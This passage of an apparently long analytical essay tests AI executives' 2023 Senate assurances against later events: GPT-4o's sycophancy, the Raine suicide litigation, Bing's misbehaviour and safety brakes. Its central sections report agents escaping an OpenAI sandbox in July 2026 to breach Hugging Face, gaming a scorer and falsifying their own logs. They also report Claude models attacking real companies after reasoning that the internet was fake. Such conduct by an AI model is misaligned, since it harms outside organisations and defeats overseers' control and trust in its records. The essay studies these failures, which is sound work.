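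Developers can address this by having the classifier read the whole conversation or keep a running score. This takes more computing power and produces more false alarms, since almost anybody who talks to a chatbot for months will say something bleak. It also means the company keeps an estimate of each user's state of mind, which many users would dislike.

A long conversation can also change how the model behaves. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After it has sent several hundred warm, agreeable and intimate messages, another of the same kind becomes more likely, which works against the training that taught it to send people to a counsellor. This could weaken the fourth step in Smith's design even if the classifier worked perfectly.

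Microsoft had reason to know this when Smith testified. In February 2023 it had limited the length of Bing Chat conversations because the chatbot behaved worse in long ones. No senator asked Smith whether his safety design worked as well late in a long conversation as at the start, and he didn't raise the issue.

Correctly detecting a dangerous message is useful only if it leads to some action. A company can run a classifier to collect statistics, to warn its staff or to change the chatbot's next reply. A legislator who hears that "a classifier identifies" dangerous messages will probably assume that it changes the reply.

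### The claim about engagement, and a model that flattered its users

Long conversations are more common when a company wants people to keep talking. Hawley asked Altman in May 2023 whether AI would intensify the fight for people's attention. Altman said it was right to worry, but that OpenAI had no advertising business and was "not trying to get them to use it more". He said the company would love people to use its product less because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run its models.

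Senator Ossoff later warned Altman that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design for engagement, with perverse results for children. Altman replied, "I think we try to design systems that do not maximize for engagement," and again mentioned the chip shortage and the absence of advertising. When Senator Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever carry advertisements, Altman said, "I wouldn't say never," but added that he liked having subscriptions.

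Altman said "try", and he was describing OpenAI in 2023. But his reasons were commercial and could easily change, and they did. OpenAI bought many more chips, and in January 2026 announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. In August 2025 it was still saying that it did not judge its success by how much time people spent, although it did pay attention to whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. People return to things that flatter them as well as things that are useful, and OpenAI cannot distinguish the two by counting returning users.

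On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised nearly everything they told it. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

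On 2 May, OpenAI said it had given the model a new reward during training, based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward had weakened an older one that limited flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, users in a trial seemed to like the update, and no test that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy.

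The episode counts both for and against OpenAI. It was able to correct the model, withdrawing the update within days, and it published an unusually frank account of its mistake. But it had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then let that approval outweigh its testers' doubts. This is fairly close to what Ossoff had warned about, although as far as OpenAI's account shows, it had not trained the model to keep people talking for as long as possible. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days.

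Eight state attorneys general made the harsher accusation when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. No court has ruled on this. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones.

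### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents sued OpenAI and Altman. Their complaint alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that over several months it drew him away from his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the conversations continued.

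On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said in a statement that its safeguards worked more reliably in common, short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when somebody first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. This admission is about the product in general and does not establish what happened to Adam. The assurances of 2023 did not mention that safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

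Three weeks later, on 16 September, Hawley chaired a Senate hearing on the harm done by AI chatbots. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified that his son had started using ChatGPT for help with homework and gradually come to confide in it, and that it had then encouraged his suicide. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died after long conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI, and an anonymous mother from Texas also testified. No AI company did. Hours before the hearing, Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages, and that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers, even in creative writing.

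In its formal reply to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken terms of use that required parental consent and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. The two sides' figures do not contradict each other, because a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to help and still do harm in other messages.

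The argument about terms of use fits badly with what Altman had told the Senate. When Ossoff asked him about children in 2023, Altman explained the same rule on parental consent and then said that "people get around those safeguards all the time". He said OpenAI therefore tried to "design a safe product" and left out some things it would have allowed if only adults were using it. A senator could reasonably have concluded that the product would be safe for a 16-year-old who had not asked his parents. Altman also told Senator Durbin that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" for their tools, though he added that users do too.

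Adam's case is now part of much larger litigation. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI and Altman coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' request for coordination concern deaths, and that two of the dead were minors. The suits arise from GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had made too flattering, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

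Coordination puts the early stages of the lawsuits before one judge but does not decide who is right. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs against both OpenAI and Microsoft. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

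OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design, because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. The claims about what ChatGPT did in Adam's case remain allegations.

### What has improved

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. In October it published its first figures on these conversations, estimating that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. At that scale, even a small rate of failure could affect a great many people. The figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused these users' distress, and many of them would presumably have turned to whatever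 was available.

OpenAI also reported test results for an update to GPT-5, which it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. In over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI put the updated model's reliability at over 95% in long conversations chosen because a model was likely to fail in them.

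The 99% that Altman gave the Senate covered requests for disallowed content, while the later 91% covers conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty, so the drop does not show that the chatbot got worse. The later figure measures something closer to what the senators were asking about, although OpenAI still chose the test, wrote the standard and graded the results.

Outside testers were less satisfied. In November 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and a Stanford University lab published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's chatbot as support for teenagers' mental health. The chatbots generally responded well to short, explicit messages about suicide and self-harm. They did much worse in longer conversations like those teenagers have, where they missed signs of trouble spread over many messages. These tests also covered conditions such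 as eating disorders and psychosis, so they don't directly contradict OpenAI's 95%. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so both sets of results are weak evidence about the chatbots of December 2026.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, after these improvements. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. A self-harm classifier would not be expected to flag either word. But The San Francisco Focal reports that the family also alleges Mathias later asked ChatGPT directly whether he should kill himself, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Smith had told the Senate that a chatbot would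 typically respond to a question about suicide by encouraging the person to get help. It is unclear from the reported allegations whether ChatGPT did so.

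## NVIDIA, 2023: the claim that AI stays where people put it

The safeguards Brad Smith described to senators in September 2023 work only if the chatbot follows its instructions. At the same hearing, William Dally offered a reassurance that did not depend on how a model behaves. Dally was chief scientist of NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train and run large AI models. He argued that an AI is a computer program, and that a program can affect only what people have connected to it. If so, people can keep even a badly behaved model harmless by being careful about what they connect to it.

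Dally claimed that AI is bounded, while conceding that it is not fully predictable. His claim is unusually easy to test because he broke it into parts and attached almost no conditions to them.

### What Dally said and what he only wrote

Dally spoke first, under oath. He said some people feared that frontier models would turn into general AI that escapes human control, but "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he called AI a software program limited by its training, its inputs and the nature of its output, and said humans would therefore always decide how much decision-making power to give it.

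His written version was bolder. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, made four claims that are worth keeping apart:

- *Location*: an AI "resides exactly where we put it".
- *Training*: it "can do only what we train it to do".
- *Connection*: it "can only affect what its outputs are connected to".
- *Power*: AI models "will never seize power by themselves" and will have only the power people give them.

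Dally's written testimony contains the strongest form of his assurance and also the best reason to doubt it, and he left both out of his spoken opening statement. The reason for doubt is a caveat that frontier models, by which he meant future models far beyond anything then in use, might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". He said developers should not release them until they were safe and did exactly what people wanted. He thought ChatGPT and its rivals were different because developers and millions of users had explored them exhaustively.

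Senator Blumenthal pressed Dally, remarking that science fiction "has a way of coming true". Dally first corrected him, saying he had been talking about general AI that gets out of control, not autonomous AI, which people already used in vehicles. He said people could keep control by keeping a human in the loop for any really critical application, meaning that a person must approve the AI's output before it takes effect. He argued that a model cannot cause a harm if nobody connects its output to something that can cause it. He thought that as long as people were careful about this, AI would not shut down the power grid or make aircraft fall out of the sky.

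This claim is weaker than the written one, but it is better because "never" has become "as long as people are careful", so legislators at least know what the assurance depends on. No one pursued the point in the written questions after the hearing. Senator Hawley sent three, about Taiwan, the supply of chips and American leadership in AI, and Dally answered each in a sentence in *Questions for the Record*.

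NVIDIA had an interest in the argument, because if AI stays where people put it, Congress can regulate the hospitals and banks that use AI and leave the chips and models largely alone. Dally accepted licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors (he used "should" in his written testimony, but "could" and only "when necessary" in his spoken statement). But he wanted AI tools to be widely available, and he told the senators that no company or country controlled a chokepoint. He also said that people could send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. This is compatible with the claim that AI stays "where we put it" only if "we" means anybody, including people the senators would not trust with it.

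### A missing wire and a locked door

Dally's example was an AI trained to answer questions. It might be able to explain how to fly an aircraft, but it cannot commandeer one because it isn't connected to any. This is true of a chatbot that only displays text for a person to read.

The claim is less obviously right about a model that writes code for a computer to run. Developers were already building such systems in 2023, as Gary Marcus had told the same subcommittee in May. If the computer is on a network, the model's output could reach a very large number of other machines unless passwords, permissions and well-written software block it. In Dally's example the AI has no connection to the aircraft, but here the connection exists, and containment depends on how well those safeguards work.

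The claim that an AI affects only what its outputs are connected to reassures a legislator only if "connected" means "connected on purpose". If the word also covers every machine the model could reach by getting past security controls, the claim is true of any AI, including one that has broken into a bank's computers.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident that followed to agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller part to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. The research model was comparable in scale to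 GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards to find out the most these models could do. It ran the test without the usual system prompts, the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's actions, or the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it produces before it acts. The monitors covered much of the company's other work but not these tests.

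The isolation was a separate precaution, and OpenAI had meant to keep it. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the other agents. It could install software packages from one shared internal service, which had limited internet access to fetch them.

There had been warnings since May, when agents in training runs started using the package service as a message board and some got onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The managers in charge of that response had not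 realized that the agents were communicating.

The company gives these dates for what followed.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet and set up a new message board |
| 9 | An agent breaks into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them on the board |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
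| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert prompts an investigation |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents were at large for eleven days before the alert that led to their discovery. By the end of those eleven days, OpenAI knew that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, but not that its own agents were responsible.

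Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data, and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. TechSpot reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack recovered about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July.

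The second company affected was the customer whose application ran on Modal. The agents took control of the application, which anyone could reach without logging in, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform. They also stored material in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", where OpenAI found no evidence of wider damage.

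Agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or interrupt its products.

### How many agents, and what they were after

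OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. METR's president, Chris Painter, then gave the main figures to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he said policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed from AI systems. The subcommittee's chair, Josh Hawley, had sat opposite Dally three years earlier.

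Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. These numbers come from *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's investigators had earlier written that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents across several models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The two figures may count different sets of tests. Either way, most of the agents never joined the board, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on it for some hours when the attack began quickly joined the attack.

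The agents wanted a better score. ExploitGym's designers had by mistake included tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags by cheating. But some had read online that the scorer would check how an agent got its flag, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack was unnecessary.

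Many agents noted in their chains of thought that the attack was out of bounds. Some withdrew, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another paused because the target was a real company that its instructions didn't cover. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent resumed, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" It had waited for approval, as Dally would have wanted, but the approval came from another agent.

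The agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all small in scale, and could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The stated purpose in these cases was always to fool the automated scorer, not people, but people who investigate such an incident rely on the same records.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential material. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to help with the analysis. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained in a September letter to OpenAI that the company had reportedly dictated the terms. The letter also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had communicated there for weeks. If the researchers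 are right that these were OpenAI's agents, the dates in the table cover only part of what happened.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Among 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, its testing partner, had misunderstood each other.

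Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and in four runs the model attacked the real one. It obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually identified the company as real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written in its chain of thought that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the date on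 the machines was in 2026. This episode is separate from the AISI exercise described earlier, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

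Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models to attack and misinformed them about where they were. It later took much of this back. In a longer assessment, it found that the models had shown *recklessness* and *biased reasoning*, reading the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it kept going in most replays.

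Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its original search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

For its longer assessment, Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of the incidents, and later Claude models did better on them. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to the real world, because the two later models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

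Even if the improvement is real, it does little to support Dally's argument. He said that the way people build and connect an AI limits what it can do, and those limits were supposed to make good behaviour unnecessary. Mythos 5.1 faced the same tests as Mythos 5 and did harm less often because it behaved better.

### How the four claims fared

The claim about *location* held in the narrow sense that the models' parameters stayed where people put them. OpenAI has reported that its agents acted on other companies' machines, but not that the model's parameters left its own, and Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out. However, a senator who hears that an AI "resides exactly where we put it" will take this as an assurance about where it can act, and OpenAI's agents acted inside at least two other companies' systems.

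Even at the time, Dally's claim that a model can do only what people train it to do was hard to reconcile with his warning, a few paragraphs earlier, about unexpected abilities. He could reply that "train" covers everything the training produces, intended or not. In that sense, the July agents did do what OpenAI had trained them to do. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced it. It believes that the unauthorised message boards grew out of exercises in which it had taught agents to work together. On this reading, the claim is true but not reassuring, because people may learn only afterwards what they have trained a model to do.

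People could have known this in 2023. OpenAI illustrated the problem with a decade-old example, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. A chief scientist in 2023 would almost certainly have known of such cases, so this part of the testimony is the hardest to excuse on the ground that nobody could have predicted what came later.

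The word *connection* in Dally's claim is ambiguous. Taken literally, the claim holds in all of these incidents. Even the July agents affected only machines that some path could reach. But OpenAI had not meant to give them that path, and they got to the machines through a service it had meant them to use for something else. In that case, the claim failed as a guide to what a connected AI might do. It holds up better in the Anthropic incidents, because people had left those machines connected, although by mistake.

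*Power* is the hardest to judge, because "seize power" can mean something much smaller in computing than in politics. On two companies' systems, the agents gained and used administrator rights that nobody had meant to give them. That contradicts the statement that AI models will have only the power people give them. But Dally was answering people who feared that AI would escape human control altogether, and nothing like that happened. OpenAI began shutting the agents out within a day of the alert, but it didn't find and shut down the last copy of the research model's family until 29 July.

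His advice to keep a human in the loop was sound, and nobody approved the agents' steps in July. But people had a chance to intervene on 27 June, when the on-call staff looked at what the agents were doing and let the test continue. A person in the loop has to understand what they are seeing and have enough time to review it. With 700 agents taking part in the attack, probably nobody could have reviewed every action. OpenAI is therefore adding automated monitors that page its staff. But Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model wrongly reasoned that the internet was fake and the monitor accepted that reasoning.

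### The defence that people opened the door

NVIDIA could reply that these cases fit Dally's statement that AI would have the power people give it, because in each one people connected the AI and removed its safeguards. OpenAI gave its agents a route to the package service. Anthropic's agents were online because two companies had misunderstood each other. Both developers had removed protections that come with their products.

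There is good evidence for this defence. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. If its current monitors had been running, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic likewise found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three original incidents. What happened in July 2026 does not show that an ordinary user's chatbot is likely to hack anyone.

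But OpenAI had chosen only to lower the safeguards. It had kept the agents in a sandbox that it had tested and believed worked, and they got out through flaws it did not know about. OpenAI did not, in any ordinary sense, "put" its agents on Hugging Face's servers or "give" them control of one.

Dally's four claims also didn't mention safeguards. He argued that the nature of software and the way people connect it set the limits, and limits of that sort should hold even with the filters and monitors switched off. Somebody will always be running models that way, because developers do it to find out what a model can do, and anyone can do it with a model whose parameters are public. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

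The remaining claim is roughly what Dally told Blumenthal, that people can keep control of AI if they are careful. This is reasonable, but it depends entirely on how careful they are. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ specialists in AI control, and both were wrong about where their agents could go. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments.

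### Power grids, aircraft and NVIDIA's view in 2026

The disasters Dally mentioned have not happened. No AI is known to have seized a power grid or brought down aircraft. The agents broke into technology companies' systems while trying to pass a test, and people regained control each time.

The closest case to his power-grid example came up at the September 2026 hearing. According to Liu, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A human attacker was using the AI, so this was not a case of an AI seizing control by itself. Still, nobody at the utility had decided to connect an AI to the water supply, and Dally's rule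 about keeping harmful equipment away from a model's output works only when people want to follow it.

In July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the company's claim that uncontrollable AI is science fiction. If he means general AI that nobody can ever stop, the incidents do not refute him. But Dally gave the Senate reasons for the claim, chiefly that AI stays where people put it and has only the power they give it, and those reasons are now much weaker. Better training and faster detection might support the same conclusion, but unlike the lack of a physical connection, both can fail without anyone noticing.

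## Microsoft, 2023: fast repairs and safety brakes

Dally argued that careful people can keep an AI where they put it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified alongside him in September 2023 and promised less. He told the senators that when Microsoft's chatbot misbehaved, the company repaired it within a day. He also proposed that Congress require an emergency brake on any AI that runs critical infrastructure. His claim about the repair can be checked against the record because it describes a past event. The brake was advice about systems that mostly did not exist yet, so it would be unfair to judge it as a promise. Both measures depend on somebody noticing that a system has gone wrong.

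### "The next day we had fixed it"

Senator Hawley wanted Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat from 13. He brought a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Hawley asked what it would say to a 13-year-old if it talked like that to an adult.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith answered that only 20,000 people had access to the chatbot at that point. He said the journalist had spent two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day "trying to break the system", a use Microsoft had not envisioned. "The next day we had fixed it," he said. He said that if the same journalist tried the same thing now, "it will not happen". He added that Microsoft, unlike the social media companies, had the capacity and the will "to fix things in hours and days".

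Smith was about right on how fast Microsoft acted. Roose had his conversation with Bing Chat on Tuesday 14 February 2023, and the Times published his account on Thursday. On Friday Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. "The next day" is accurate if Smith was counting from publication, though the limits came three days after the conversation.

Smith was less fair to Roose. Roose did push the chatbot by asking about its hidden wishes, and he said so in his article. But when he tried to change the subject, it kept writing that it loved him. Bing was also hostile that week to people who weren't trying to break it. When one user asked for cinema times for the new *Avatar* film, Bing argued with them about what year it was.

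### What Microsoft repaired

Two days before it imposed the limit, Microsoft had written that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies. The limit of five exchanges protected users by preventing the long conversations that triggered this behavior, but it did not fix the underlying fault. The model itself was probably the same on Friday as it had been on Tuesday, since retraining and testing a large model takes much longer than that.

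Developers can repair a chatbot in several ways, which differ in what they leave untouched.

| Repair | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the length of conversations | The product | The company later raises the limit |
| Filter messages or replies | Software around the model | Someone uses wording the filter misses |
| Write new instructions | Text the model receives | A user talks the model out of them |
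| Go back to an earlier version | Which model answers | The earlier version has faults of its own |
| Retrain | The model's parameters | A situation arises that the training did not cover |

Smith's word "fixed" could refer to any of these. Which one the company chose may not matter to users until it relaxes the restriction. Microsoft raised the limit to six exchanges within days and to 30 by June, so by the time Smith testified, Bing Chat was allowing conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. If the chatbot was still behaving well, the February limit cannot have been the whole reason, and Microsoft must have changed something else or been lucky. Smith mentioned a "safety architecture" but did not say what Microsoft had changed to stop this behaviour, so the senators could not judge whether the repair would last.

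Restrictions also tend to block harmless uses. For a while after the February changes, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user asked how it felt about being a search engine. Retraining can be more precise, but it doesn't offer certainty either. A developer can show that the behaviour has become rare in the conversations its testers tried, but not that the model can no longer produce it.

### Earlier complaints and later repeats

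Smith said Microsoft "didn't envision that use", and as far as anyone knows, that is true of a two-hour conversation about love. But Microsoft had received at least one warning that its chatbot could become hostile to users. In November 2022, more than two months before the launch, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Bing chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving and had said that complaining was useless because nobody would listen. Microsoft later said it had been testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

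In June 2024, after first denying it, Microsoft confirmed to The New York Times that some Bing users in those trials had received results from an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had run the tests before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed them. It is unclear whether the person on the forum was talking to that version. One complaint on a support forum is also easy to miss, and this one described rudeness rather than a declaration of love. Even so, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose in February 2023 that nobody could have discovered such things in the laboratory, when a trial with real users had apparently already discovered something quite similar.

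The odd behaviour returned in February 2024, after Microsoft had renamed the chatbot Copilot. Users found that if they addressed it as "SupremacyAGI", it would claim to control the world's devices and demand worship. Microsoft called this an exploit and added precautions. That same week, Bloomberg reported that Copilot had told a user who mentioned suicide that he might have nothing to live for. Microsoft said it had strengthened its filters and that people had deliberately written such prompts to get round its safety systems, but the user said he had done nothing particularly tricky.

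Smith's narrow prediction may well have held, since nobody appears to have shown that Roose's conversation could be reproduced. But his broader suggestion that Microsoft had dealt with the problem did not hold up. The model behind Copilot had probably changed by 2024, and that year's fault may have been a new one. That would excuse the engineers of 2023, but it would also mean that a company has to repeat and recheck its repairs with every new model.

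Microsoft quickly stopped the failure people had reported, so in that sense it could correct its chatbot. OpenAI did the same with its flattering model in 2025, but neither case shows that a developer can quickly remove the tendency behind such a failure.

### Hawley's objection

Hawley objected that the repair came "after the fact", though he did not dispute its speed. When Smith said Microsoft could learn from the experience of real people, Hawley replied that this was what worried him: "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig." He said Microsoft was welcome to learn from the failures of its own scientists.

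Smith agreed that nobody of any age should be a guinea pig, but said that technology "does require real users". He gave the example of an eighth grader who could now get algebra help that wasn't available a year earlier. When Hawley said this meant asking parents to trust Microsoft, Smith replied that he wasn't asking for trust, and that this was why the senators' proposed framework had a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet. Smith didn't commit to a higher age limit, joking that his colleagues let him out to speak on the principle that he not make news without talking to them first. Afterwards he told GeekWire that for a pupil of 14 or 15, Bing Chat offered "way more benefit than the risk of abuse".

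Smith and Hawley each made a point the other didn't answer. Smith was right that some faults appear only in use, and the Bing episode is decent evidence for it. But comparing total benefits and risks doesn't address Hawley's complaint about who is harmed while the company learns. The child who gets help with algebra may not be the child the chatbot harms, and neither has agreed to take part in a trial. Hawley's remedy was also incomplete, because an age limit of 18 would have done nothing for Roose, who is an adult.

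How much the objection matters depends on how bad the first failure is. When a chatbot declared its love to a newspaper columnist, Microsoft could learn from the failure with little lasting damage. Nobody would accept learning from failures this way in a system that runs the water supply, and Smith did not suggest it.

### How a safety brake would work

Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony, began with the lift. People worried about what would happen if the cables failed, until Elisha Otis developed a brake that caught the car before it fell. Cities then required such brakes in their building codes. Smith added circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses and collision avoidance systems in aircraft. Where a failure could do widespread harm, he argued, the law often requires a back-up system and people who are able to use it. He wanted the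 same for highly capable AI that controls the power grid, traffic or the emergency services. (The official transcript of his spoken version prints "safety breaks", which is nearly the opposite of what he meant.)

His plan had at least four parts:

1. Regulators decide which systems need a brake. They might start with those that act on large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run at least partly by themselves, and could cause large-scale harm if they failed.
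2. Developers build the brake into those systems. It must be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to disengage or switch off the AI if it behaves in an unintended way.
3. Deployers, such as an electricity company, test and monitor the system regularly. They have to prove that they can work the brake.
4. The system runs only on licensed computing infrastructure, whose operator can intervene if the first brake fails.

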